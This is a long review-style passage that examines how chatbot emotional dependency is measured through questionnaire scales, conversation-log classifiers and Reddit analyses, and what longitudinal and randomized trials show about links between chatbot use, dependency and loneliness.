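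Choosing items can also remove part of the construct. For *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 31 students who rated themselves as highly dependent, then drafted 51 items on eight themes, including virtual intimacy. After they deleted items that did not load clearly on a single factor, 20 items remained in four dimensions, and virtual intimacy was not one of them. These dimensions correlate with each other at 0.50 to 0.77, much more strongly than those of the AIDep-22. Their scale therefore suggests that AI dependence among Chinese students is a fairly unified problem, while the AIDep-22 suggests four nearly separate ones.

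The LLM-D12 gives separate scores for using a language model to make decisions and for treating it as company. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version* tested it on 386 people in Spain, all of whom used a model almost daily or felt significantly dependent on one. Two factors fitted their answers much better than one, although the fit was still mediocre (RMSEA = 0.10). More worryingly, agreeing that the model "adds to my social life" raises a person's relationship dependency score, although most people would call that a benefit. Another item combines feeling less alone with having less need to talk to others, so someone who feels less alone but still wants to talk to others as much as before has no good way to answer. The paper accepts that dependency as measured by the LLM-D12 does not necessarily imply dysfunction, so a high score is closer to evidence of reliance than of harm.

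The AIED, the five-item scale from Wei and colleagues, is the most narrowly emotional. Its items cover turning to chatbots for comfort, emotional relief and a sense of being understood. This is emotional reliance, which need not be dependency, despite the scale's name. *Emotional dependence on AI chatbots* reports that a single factor explained 69% of the variation in the items among Chinese adolescents. The scale's correlation with a general measure of chatbot dependence was 0.67, so the two share about 45% of their variation. This shows that they are related, but not that either measures dependency.

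Two further scales come from research on human relationships. The Affective Dependence Scale measured dependence on a human partner before researchers adapted it for AI. The version Milton and colleagues used includes the item "When an AI chatbot distances itself from me I feel an unbearable emptiness". It is hard to say what it would mean for a chatbot to distance itself, so people may disagree with the item only because it makes no sense to them. The Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale, from Yang and Oshio, scores anxious and avoidant attachment to AI separately. Adding the two scores together to measure dependency would be a mistake, because people with high avoidance scores are uncomfortable getting close to AI.

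### Labels that don't match the items

Dagnino and colleagues looked past the names of the scales. For each study whose items they could retrieve, they compared the kind of problematic use that the researchers said they were studying with what the items actually covered. The two matched in only one of the six studies framed as emotional dependence, because most of the others measured addictive behaviour. Studies framed as cognitive overreliance did little better, with two matches out of seven. Even among the 15 studies of addiction or compulsive use, only seven used items that were clearly about that. (A few studies count towards two of these groups.)

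One study of students presented AI dependence mainly as a behavioural problem, but not all of its items fit that description. "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" concerns loss of control, the "intimate friend" item that Dennis might have accepted concerns affection, and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information" concerns preference. If three students each agreed strongly with a different one of these items and rejected the other two, they would get identical scores, although one finds it hard to stop using ChatGPT, one is fond of it and one only prefers it for finding information.

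Mismatches like this change what a finding means. One study framed as research on emotional dependence found that lonelier adolescents were more dependent on AI, but it measured dependence with an adapted smartphone addiction scale. Lonely adolescents may become emotionally dependent on chatbots, but the study found only that they score higher on questions first written about phones.

Studies that use the same scale aren't necessarily comparable either. Researchers have used one scale, originally based on psychiatric criteria for compulsive behaviour, in studies of compulsive use and in a study of cognitive overreliance. Ten of the 37 studies used questionnaires that their own authors had written, and only three of those tested the questionnaire with factor analysis.

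Matching items to concepts requires judgement, and other reviewers would probably classify some items differently. Reclassifying a few would still leave a large gap between what researchers said they were measuring and what they asked. Dagnino and colleagues searched for studies in July 2025, before the AIDep-22 appeared.

### People who call themselves dependent

Milton and colleagues compared young adults' scale answers with what they wrote about dependence in response to open-ended questions in an online questionnaire. Among the 74 who called themselves dependent, the median answer to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2 out of 4. For items about damaged relationships, failed attempts to cut down and difficulty controlling their use, the median was 1, the lowest possible answer.

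Participants said in their own words that they turned to chatbots constantly, for almost everything, and handed over work they used to do themselves. One programmer had noticed their coding skills declining. Another participant felt the need to consult a chatbot before making a decision, and a third felt almost helpless without one when facing a new problem. Milton and colleagues conclude that dependence measures should cover declining skills, loss of confidence and delegation.

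They may well be right, but their questionnaire may have encouraged a mild reading of the word. They had mentioned in it that people can be "dependent" on glasses to see, to avoid suggesting that dependence is always bad. Anyone who thinks of chatbots that way can consistently say that they are dependent on them but don't rely on them too much. The researchers had also removed items that overlapped, so the study did not cleanly test the original scales. Only five of the 74 participants used chatbots for companionship, so the study provides little evidence on whether the scales would miss someone who is emotionally dependent on a companion app.

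Some of what these young adults described appears in other scales. The AIDep-22 has items about declining ability to solve problems alone, and the LLM-D12 has one about feeling less confident in decisions without the model. So what a study misses depends partly on which questionnaire the researcher chooses.

### Anxiety, depression and asking the same thing twice

If a scale measures a harmful condition, we might expect high scorers to be more distressed than low scorers. Barrios, Torales and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, tested this in Paraguay with a Spanish translation of the AICDS. Among 200 students, dependence scores correlated only weakly with anxiety (0.07) and depressive symptoms (0.10), and neither correlation was statistically significant. Students who screened positive for anxiety scored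 about three points higher on the dependence scale, which runs from 8 to 56, but anxiety no longer predicted dependence scores once the researchers adjusted for age, sex, type of university and field of study.

This doesn't show that emotional dependency is harmless, because only 5% of the students used chatbots mainly for emotional support. Most used them to resolve academic doubts. The item with the strongest loading was about life without chatbots being uncomfortable, and plenty of contented people would agree with that about any household convenience. The AICDS may be measuring how far chatbots have become part of someone's routine, which has no obvious reason to be associated with depression.

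Chen and colleagues found much stronger links with the CAIDS. Among 892 Chinese students, the total score correlated at 0.49 with anxiety and 0.43 with depression. The negative impact subscale correlated even more strongly with social problems, at 0.78 for difficulties in friendships and 0.79 for difficulties in the family.

However, that subscale covers conflict between AI use and real-life relationships, while the family measure asks whether students feel more distant from their relatives. A student who has drifted away from her parents could report this on both questionnaires, which would inflate the correlation. The uncontrollability subscale overlaps less with the outcomes but still had substantial correlations with the same difficulties (0.55 and 0.54), so shared wording probably doesn't explain everything. But the total CAIDS score had almost no correlation with overall well-being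 (−0.05), which is odd if it measures a condition that seriously damages people's lives.

Dagnino and colleagues found a similar problem in a study that related anxiety about AI to a dependence score. Some of the dependence items were also about anxiety. Researchers can check for this by removing the overlapping items and seeing how much of the correlation remains.

### Who counts as dependent?

Researchers need a cut-off score to say how many people are dependent, and nobody has established a clinical one for these scales. The AICDS has no cut-off, so Barrios and colleagues treat its scores as a matter of degree. The AIDep-22 has three bands, and Wu and colleagues call it a diagnostic tool, but they did not compare the bands with clinicians' judgements.

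Chatbot dependency has no recognised diagnosis, so researchers cannot check a dependency questionnaire against one, as they have done for depression. Barrios and colleagues screened for depression using a two-question test with a cut-off of 3 out of 6. Earlier research had compared that cut-off with diagnoses of major depression and found that it correctly identified about 83% of people with the condition and about 92% of those without it.

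Even a cut-off that accurate could be misleading. If 5% of 1,000 users were dependent, a test with the same accuracy would correctly flag about 42 of the 50 dependent users and wrongly flag about 76 of the other 950. The survey would report a prevalence of about 12% instead of 5%, and nearly two-thirds of the people it flagged would not be dependent. Vasiliu cites a study in which 17% of Chinese adolescents were classed as AI-dependent at first and 24% a semester later. The rise is interesting, but neither percentage reliably shows how many adolescents had a clinical problem. The study used an adapted smartphone addiction scale, and nobody knows how many of those it flagged would meet a clinician's standard.

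The samples limit such claims further. More than half of the 37 studies in the review by Dagnino and colleagues used university students, and 17 came from China. Students often have deadlines and tedious assignments, which give them reasons other than comfort to use chatbots. Many AIDep-22 items mention studies or academic tasks, so they don't apply to Dennis, who has no coursework and mostly wants to talk about his son. A scale that works well for students might not detect any dependency in him.

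### What the scales are good for

Questionnaires are still useful. Five items take about a minute to answer, so researchers can give them to thousands of adolescents, whereas careful interviews with that many people would be very expensive. Questionnaires can also cover experiences away from the screen, such as how someone feels on a day without the app. Researchers can also use them to compare groups, provided the items work the same way in each. The AIED passed statistical tests of this for boys and girls and for different stages of education, and the LLM-D12 has kept its two-part structure in English, Arabic and Spanish.

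A scale can be useful for comparisons even if nobody knows what score marks the start of dependency. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, people who felt more dependent tended to give higher ratings to always needing chatbots to be available (a correlation of 0.50) and to feeling uneasy without them (0.46). Those items rank people roughly by how dependent they feel, but they don't show who has a problem. That may be enough for a researcher studying whether the same people's scores rise over several months.

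To improve the scales, Dagnino and colleagues recommend separating the amount of use from distress and impairment, testing scores against evidence of real impairment, and comparing existing scales before writing new ones. An easier first step would be to give each scale to people who rarely use AI and rewrite any item they agree with.

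## What can conversation logs show about emotional dependency?

Questionnaires depend on people's accounts of their own chatbot use, and people may misremember it or agree with whatever they read. Conversation logs avoid this problem by recording what users typed, and the large companies have logs from hundreds of millions of people. But logs contain only what users chose to type. Researchers also have to make several decisions to reduce millions of conversations to one percentage, and each decision can change the result a great deal.

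### From messages to a percentage

Researchers cannot read millions of private conversations themselves, so they use classifiers, which are now usually language models with written instructions. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built 25 of them for OpenAI. One checks whether the chatbot has called the user by a pet name such as "honey". The model receives a definition of the behavior and a snippet of conversation, and outputs yes, no or unsure.

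The classifiers work in two stages. Five broad ones check a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-doubt or potential dependence. If a relevant one finds any, narrower classifiers look for specific behaviors, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection. Otherwise the researchers assume the narrower ones would have found nothing. This saves a lot of computing, but the second stage can't catch anything the first misses.

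The researchers then need a rule for combining the labels. In the standard version of this method, one flagged message is enough to flag the whole conversation, which makes long conversations look worse. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false flag in a conversation of n messages is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

That is about 10% for ten messages and 63% for a hundred. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias. For their main analysis of ChatGPT users, they had the model label each conversation as a whole instead.

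Finally, the reported rate depends on whether it is a share of messages, conversations or users. Suppose 100 people each have ten conversations with a chatbot in a week, and each conversation contains 20 messages. Five of these people have one bad evening, and each types two messages that suggest dependence in a single conversation. Then 0.05% of messages suggest dependence, as do 0.5% of conversations and 5% of users. All three figures are correct, so a company could truthfully publish whichever it preferred. The share of users can also rise with the length of the period studied. If five different people have a bad evening each week, it will be 20% after four weeks.

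### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". Here "attachment" means something closer to dependency, because OpenAI's guidelines distinguish healthy engagement from concerning patterns, such as an exclusive attachment at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations.

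*Who's in Charge?* cites a figure of over 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, so a share of 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people a week. Over a year, the share could range from 0.15%, if the same people show these signs every week, to nearly 8%, if a completely new group does so each week. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between. Where it falls matters because someone who clings to a chatbot for a week after a bereavement probably needs less help than someone who has done so all year.

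If the two figures come from the same labels, they can also be combined to estimate what share of the flagged users' messages show signs of heightened attachment. The share is about a fifth if these users write as many messages as everyone else, and only about 4% if they write five times as many. So even these users may spend most of their time with ChatGPT on ordinary things such as recipes and spreadsheets.

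OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods improve, and that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. A drop in the figure to 0.10% next year wouldn't necessarily mean that fewer people were in trouble.

The company's earlier study, by Phang and colleagues, looked at emotional use more broadly. It covered over 3 million conversations in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode from late 2024 and early 2025. The researchers compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who were among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary of the project, reports that the vast majority of conversations contained no signs of empathy, affection or support. Even among power users, only a small group had emotionally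 expressive conversations much of the time. Members of this group were more likely to agree with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend".

This concentration is probably the study's most useful finding. If a small group has most of the emotional conversations, the platform-wide average could stay flat while those people got much worse.

The claim that emotional engagement is rare rests on limited evidence. The classifiers covered only English conversations, and the researchers had validated each one against only a small set of internal examples. The results also concern people who chose to use voice. In a preliminary sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most classifiers gave positive results three to ten times as often for voice as for text. But in the accompanying randomised trial, which assigned people to voice or text, text users showed more emotional cues. The higher rates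 for voice in the preliminary sample may therefore reflect differences in the people who choose it. Signs of affection or support-seeking are at most evidence of emotional reliance, so the study can't show how many users were dependent.

The study's summary describes an analysis of "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions", while the paper reports roughly 36 million classifications of just over 3 million conversations. The "interactions" appear to be these classifications, about twelve for each conversation, so a reader could easily think the study was about twelve times larger than it was.

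### What Anthropic does not count as dependency

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, sampled about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. It mainly examined how often Claude might distort users' beliefs, values or actions, but it also rated factors that could make such distortion more likely, including attachment, dependency and vulnerability. A small model screened out about 93% of the conversations as irrelevant, and a larger model rated the remaining 110,233 from none to severe.

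In the study, 3,850 conversations (about 0.26% of the sample) showed moderate or severe dependency, and 4,150 (about 0.28%) showed moderate or severe attachment. Moderate or severe vulnerability was far more common, appearing in 31,222 conversations (2.1%). Most people who turned to Claude in a difficult situation therefore showed no clear sign of depending on it.

The instructions for the dependency classifier are unusually explicit about what should not count. None of the following is enough by itself:

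- long, frequent or intense conversations
- sharing vulnerable things, or working through feelings at length, if the user still functions and has other support
- asking for advice in many areas of life
- calling the AI a friend or speaking to it affectionately, which belongs under attachment
- seeking reassurance or permission, which belongs under delegating one's judgement
- role play

The rating depends mainly on what happens when the AI is unavailable. Someone who talks to Claude for hours but could happily do without it should be rated "none". One example of severe dependency is a user who can't decide what to have for lunch without an urge to open the app. These rules are consistent with much of the sceptics' criticism of treating ordinary use as a disorder, and Ruth, who talks to her chatbot for three hours a day, would not count as dependent.

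Conversation logs are a poor source of evidence about emotional dependency. Users can't type to a chatbot during an outage, so a classifier can detect their distress about it only if they describe it afterwards or worry about it in advance. The researchers also analysed each conversation separately, so they would not know that a user had come back in a new conversation six times in one night unless she mentioned it. Dependent users who never discuss their dependence would not be counted in the 0.26%.

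The rules also leave room for disagreement about the threshold. One example of moderate dependency is a person with chronic anxiety who uses the AI three or four times a week. This person has a therapist and a supportive partner, and manages without the AI when necessary, though it is harder and takes longer. Many people would say that they, too, can manage without a good friend but find it harder and slower.

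The researchers checked the model's ratings against one person's ratings of 50 conversations on seven scales. The model gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale, since a model that always answered "mild" would do so unless the human had chosen "severe". An error of one level can also move a conversation across the line between mild and moderate, on which the prevalence figures depend. The initial screening also wrongly removed about 9% of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating for attachment, dependency or a related factor.

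The study also found that signs of vulnerability and the other risk factors became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this increase is hard to interpret. Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations for long, so the researchers measured the change in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users may have become more vulnerable, or more willing to talk about problems they already had. Vulnerable users may also have started leaving more ratings.

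### When sharing your life counts as a warning sign

Nguyen and colleagues had human coders label conversations from Character.AI and Replika for 14 behaviours relevant to emotional overreliance and 35 kinds of harm. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 72 of the 114 transcripts (63.2%). But only 9.8% of users' messages contained one, and five transcripts accounted for about 61% of those messages. Some transcripts also covered many sessions, which gave them more chances to include at least one of the behaviours than a single session would have.

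The two most common behaviours were sharing one's private life (608 instances) and treating the AI as a genuine companion (457), which together made up 62% of all instances. Neither is a very good sign of overreliance, which Nguyen and colleagues define as reliance that is increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to autonomy. For example, telling a chatbot that your parents have been fighting would count as sharing your private life, and asking the AI for a story about its "life as a spy" was counted as treating it as a companion.

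The behaviours closest to the definition were much rarer:

| Behaviour | Instances | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the AI authority over emotional judgements | 87 | 13 |
| Calling the AI uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 16 | 5 |
| Feeling less need to talk to other people | 5 | 5 |
| Returning compulsively after trying to stop | 1 | 1 |

Even if none of these transcripts overlapped, they would total 24 of the 114, or 21%. Adding the 16 in which users relied on the AI for comfort would raise the maximum to 40, or 35%. So the 63.2% figure depends heavily on behaviours that are common in any close relationship and in many casual ones.

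Compulsive return is probably the clearest sign of dependency on the list, but transcripts are badly suited to detecting it. They usually show that a user came back, but not that she had deleted the app that morning and sworn never to open it again. The single case found therefore doesn't show that compulsion is rare. The coders also agreed less about this behaviour than any other.

Another problem is that the taxonomy counts dependency as both a behaviour and a harm. It defines the behaviour, "emotional dependence", as relying on the AI for comfort, relief or closeness, and the harm, "dependency", as relying on it for support, guidance or decisions in a way that may be excessive. One example of the harm is a user who thanked her chatbot because talking to it had made her feel better. The study reports that the behaviour and the harm occurred together 11 times, but this is weak evidence that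 dependence leads to harm, because the coders may have been labelling the same thing twice.

Dependency was the second most common harm, after negative emotions. Many of the other instances of harm involved anger or distress at something the chatbot had said. For example, a man told his Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it asked for his name. He had good reason to be upset, but tactless replies are not what most people worry about with AI companions.

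The 10.5% figure comes from the twelve transcripts that contained any harm. With so few, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 6% to 18%, and it doesn't account for how people who donate their conversations may differ from those who don't.

### Small errors and rare conditions

OpenAI's and Anthropic's samples are so large that chance hardly affects their figures, but a larger sample doesn't make a classifier more accurate. False alarms can still outnumber real cases, as they did with the questionnaire cut-off, and this is more likely the rarer the condition is.

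Suppose 0.15% of a million users are dependent, and a classifier detects 90% of them (its *sensitivity*) and classifies 99% of everyone else as not dependent (its *specificity*).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not dependent | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 1.13% of users, more than seven times the share who are actually dependent. Only about 12% of the people it flags are dependent, so if the company messaged all of them to express concern, most of the messages would go to people who are not.

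When researchers know a classifier's error rates, they can correct the total. If p is the true prevalence, Se the sensitivity, Sp the specificity and q the share flagged, then:

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, this is (0.011335 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0015, or 0.15%. The correction recovers the correct overall rate, but it can't show which flagged users are dependent.

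It also requires precise knowledge of the specificity. Researchers would get a prevalence of 0.04% if they believed the specificity was 98.9%, and 0.26% if they believed it was 99.1%. At 98.8%, the answer would be negative, which is impossible. To estimate the specificity to within about a tenth of a percentage point, they would have to check by hand roughly 10,000 users who are not dependent. Companies have good privacy reasons not to let staff read that many people's most personal conversations, but without such checks they can't know their error rates this precisely.

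If 0.15% is simply the share of users that OpenAI's own classifier flagged, the classifier's specificity must be at least 99.85%, because at 99% false alarms alone would come to about 1% of users. The true share could still be well above or below 0.15%. It would be 0.30% if every flag is correct but the classifier finds only half of the real cases, and about 0.08% if half the flags are wrong and it finds 90% of the real cases. OpenAI's post doesn't give the error rates needed to choose between these estimates.

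Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace their human coders. Their best detector for users treating the AI as a companion found 79% of the real instances, and 63% of its flags were correct. But they had built the test so that one message in five was a real instance, compared with about one in 28 in the full set of transcripts. At that lower rate, with the same error rates, only about 20% of the flags would be correct. That estimate is probably too low, since many of the other test messages were deliberately difficult, but the researchers warn that their scores don't show how precise the detectors would be in real use.

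### Complaints, protests and other denominators

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that many users had grown fond of, with GPT-5. This gave researchers a chance to see how people react when a chatbot they care about goes away, which company logs mostly can't show.

*Emotional Attachment to ChatGPT Surged After GPT-4o, Reddit Study Finds* (2026) summarises an analysis of 137,154 posts on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT from December 2022 to November 2025. Signs of emotional dependence began to rise almost immediately after GPT-4o launched. At least 30.5% of complaints about GPT-5 showed emotional engagement, which the researchers contrasted with a figure of 1.9% from OpenAI. They argued that how often people use ChatGPT emotionally doesn't show how much it matters to them.

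The two figures are compatible. If 1.9% of users were emotionally engaged with ChatGPT and were about 23 times as likely as other users to complain about GPT-5, they would write 30.5% of the complaints. This wouldn't be very surprising, since someone who has lost a confidant has more reason to post than someone who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheet formulas and notices a change in tone. The trend on the forum is probably more informative than the percentage because it compares posts from the same place over time, though the mix of people posting there may have changed.

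The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a smaller study of 1,482 posts from #Keep4o, the campaign to bring back GPT-4o. About 27% of the posts showed emotional attachment. Some users had named the model or thought of it as a friend, and some grieved for it. The study found that attachment explained only part of the protest, and that the main cause was OpenAI changing the model without giving users a choice. Angry posts about losing a model are therefore not enough to show that the people who wrote them were dependent on it.

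These percentages have different denominators, so they answer different questions:

| Figure | Share of what? | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | ChatGPT users active in a week | How many people show signs of a concerning attachment each week? |
| 0.03% | ChatGPT messages | How much of what people type shows such signs? |
| 0.26% | Claude conversations in one week | How often do users reveal that they have trouble functioning without Claude? |
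| 63.2% | Donated companion-app transcripts | How many include any of 14 behaviours, many of them harmless? |
| 9.8% | User messages in those transcripts | How much of the conversation consists of such behaviours? |
| 10.5% | Donated companion-app transcripts | How many show harm in the chat itself? |
| At least 30.5% | Reddit complaints about GPT-5 | How often do feelings come up when people complain? |
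| About 27% | #Keep4o posts | How many protest posts express attachment? |

Even the two most similar figures are hard to compare. OpenAI's figure for users is lower than Anthropic's figure for conversations, although we would normally expect the share of users to be higher, because each user has many chances in a week to write something that a classifier will flag. Perhaps Claude's users are more dependent, or perhaps a few of them have very many conversations. Anthropic's definition may also be looser in practice, or OpenAI's classifier may miss more cases. The published figures don't rule out any of these explanations.

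### Connecting the logs to the people

Logs are more informative when researchers combine them with other evidence about the same users. *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, a small 2026 study, compared 168 people's answers to a standard attachment survey with 19,930 messages from their ChatGPT histories. People with high attachment anxiety showed more dependence on ChatGPT and more emotional engagement with it, while people who tended to avoid closeness were less likely to trust it.

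Using several indicators also helps when people's descriptions of their own use don't match their behaviour. A man might say that he uses Character.AI for entertainment, but describe his favourite character as his best friend and confide in it every night about his marriage. His description of the character or his chat history would identify him as using it for companionship, even though his answer to a survey question about his main purpose would not. A 2026 study of character-chatbot users by Zhang and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* identified companionship in several ways. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the study found that companion-oriented use was associated with lower well-being among regular users. If a result like this holds however researchers identify companionship, it is less likely to depend on the choice of indicator, although it still doesn't show whether the chatbot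 made anyone unhappy.

A better test of the classifiers themselves would be to interview random samples of flagged and unflagged users, with their consent, about their sleep, work and friends, and about what they do when the chatbot is down. The unflagged sample would have to be very large because so few of those users would be dependent. But the interviews would provide the missing error rates, and they might identify people like Dennis, whose messages may never mention that he has stopped phoning his son.

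## Does chatbot use cause dependency and loneliness, and which outcomes show it?

Even complete logs and careful interviews can't show how the same people would have fared without a chatbot. If people who confide in chatbots are lonelier than people who don't, loneliness may have led them to the chatbot, the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or something else, such as a divorce, may have caused both the loneliness and the chatbot use. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to follow people over time or change how much they use chatbots.

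### Which comes first?

Following people over time helps because causes come before their effects. Let L be a person's loneliness and C their use of chatbots for company, at one survey (t) and the next (t + 1). Researchers can estimate two equations of roughly this form:

Lₜ₊₁ = aLₜ + bCₜ + e

Cₜ₊₁ = cCₜ + dLₜ + u

If b is positive, people who use chatbots more become lonelier than their earlier loneliness would predict. If d is positive, lonelier people go on to use chatbots more. The terms e and u cover everything else.

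Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, found evidence that social chatbot use and loneliness each predict the other. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, they surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year. At each survey, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people whose use had increased tended to feel more isolated four months later.

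However, the evidence that chatbots increase isolation comes from a single question about emotional isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, less connected people still turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use no longer predicted a significant loss of connection. The broader measure is more stable, so it may be slow to show a real change. Alternatively, the single-question result may be a fluke, which is more likely in an exploratory analysis like this one.

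Chatbot use that comes before loneliness doesn't necessarily cause it. Suppose a man's marriage begins to fail in January. He starts confiding in a chatbot, and by May he has moved out and feels isolated. The failing marriage caused both the chatbot use and the isolation. Folk and Dunn asked about major life events such as breakups and found that these didn't predict more chatbot use four months later. That makes some explanations of this kind less likely, but a marriage can be unhappy for years before the breakup that a survey would record.

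The year-long study of Character.AI users, *Living with AI Companions*, has a similar weakness. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants took the second survey. Their chatbot use at the start had no significant direct association with their well-being a year later, but it had an indirect one. Heavier users at the start tended to be heavier users at the end, and heavier users at the end spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so the study can't show which of these changed first.

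Interviews suggest that distress often precedes the use of AI companions. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes an Aalto University study in which 18 active users often reported turning to AI companions during periods of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown. The researchers also found more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts in Replika users' Reddit posts than in those of comparison groups. People already in distress might well write such posts whichever app they used.

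### Assigned use and chosen use

Random assignment deals with this problem because it doesn't depend on participants' circumstances, such as their marriages. But it only supports conclusions about what the researchers randomised.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the four-week trial that accompanied OpenAI's study of conversation logs. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Each person got one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or anything they liked). This made nine groups of about 109 people. The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

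The revised version of the paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. But people who chose to spend longer with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and scored higher for dependence and problematic use, even after adjusting for their scores at the start. Because the researchers didn't assign how long people spent with the chatbot, this correlation doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely. For example, if someone's friends moved away in the second week, that might have made them both lonelier and more likely to use ChatGPT.

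The first version of the paper reported that, among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users. This comparison can mislead because voice also affected how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and users of the engaging voice averaged 6.16. A text user who talked for six minutes was therefore unusually keen, perhaps because she was lonely, while six minutes was typical for users of the engaging voice. Comparing the two could make voice look beneficial even if it had no effect on loneliness or dependence.

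The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across all conditions over the month, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. A trial like this could also easily miss serious harm to a few people. If 2% of participants became severely dependent and rose by two points on the five-point dependence scale, while nobody else changed, the average would rise by only 0.04 points, which would be very hard to detect in groups of this size. Most participants had never used a companion chatbot, and they averaged about five minutes a day, so the results are weak evidence about people like Ruth, who talks to hers for three hours.

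### Relief after a chat, loneliness after a month

Chatbots seem to relieve loneliness for a short time. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among those who talked to the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to a person. It didn't change significantly among those who watched YouTube, and it rose from 41.2 to 46.1 among those who did nothing. The chatbot ran on GPT-3, which is very weak by current standards.

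A later experiment compared a friendly companion with an unemotional assistant and a bot that could only help with tasks such as grammar and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion, 2.1 with the assistant and not at all with the limited bot. People who used the companion felt much more "heard", and this statistically accounted for most of its advantage.

De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether the relief continued over a week of daily conversations. On average, loneliness was 36.6 before each day's chat and 30.7 after it. The control group, which only answered questions about loneliness, scored 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. So the chatbot group was usually less lonely than the control group just after a conversation, but there is little sign that the relief lasted until the next day. The control group also became less lonely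 over the week, possibly because being asked every day felt supportive.

That last result is a reason for caution about studies that only compare people before and after. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Some of that decline could come from the attention participants received.

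Trials that measured loneliness after several weeks have been less encouraging. *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* reports an experiment with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, they talked to a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted another student, or wrote short journal entries. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot eased negative mood, but only the students who had texted another student were less lonely two weeks later. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to express empathy in return to a person, and caring for someone else may help people feel less alone.

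The largest trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), found harm. It asked half of a sample of French adults (12,365 people in total, according to Osmonbekov) to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. Those assigned to the conversations became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives, and they ate more dinners alone. Yet they rated the conversations as pleasant, so a company that surveyed its users right after each chat could have missed the harm.

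The direction of the effect is clearer than its size or cause. Fréget and colleagues planned the trial to detect effects as small as 0.06 standard deviations, so even a consistent harm may be slight for most people. The harm may also have little to do with AI. Their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), suggests that daily conversations might either support people or encourage them to ruminate. A man who spends ten minutes every evening describing his problems might feel worse whether he uses a chatbot or a diary. A control group that kept a diary, like the one in the student trial, would help separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of describing problems every day.

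### Giving up AI for two weeks

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that took chatbots away from users instead of providing them. The researchers randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT histories for messages sent from other devices.

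Loneliness fell more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks (β = −0.10, or a tenth of a standard deviation). Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference was −0.16. These effects are small: with a difference of 0.10, a random person from the two-week group would be less lonely than a random person from the group that gave up AI for less time about 53% of the time. The two-week group also reported more social support and saw more people in person, but the researchers found no significant effect on mood or general well-being.

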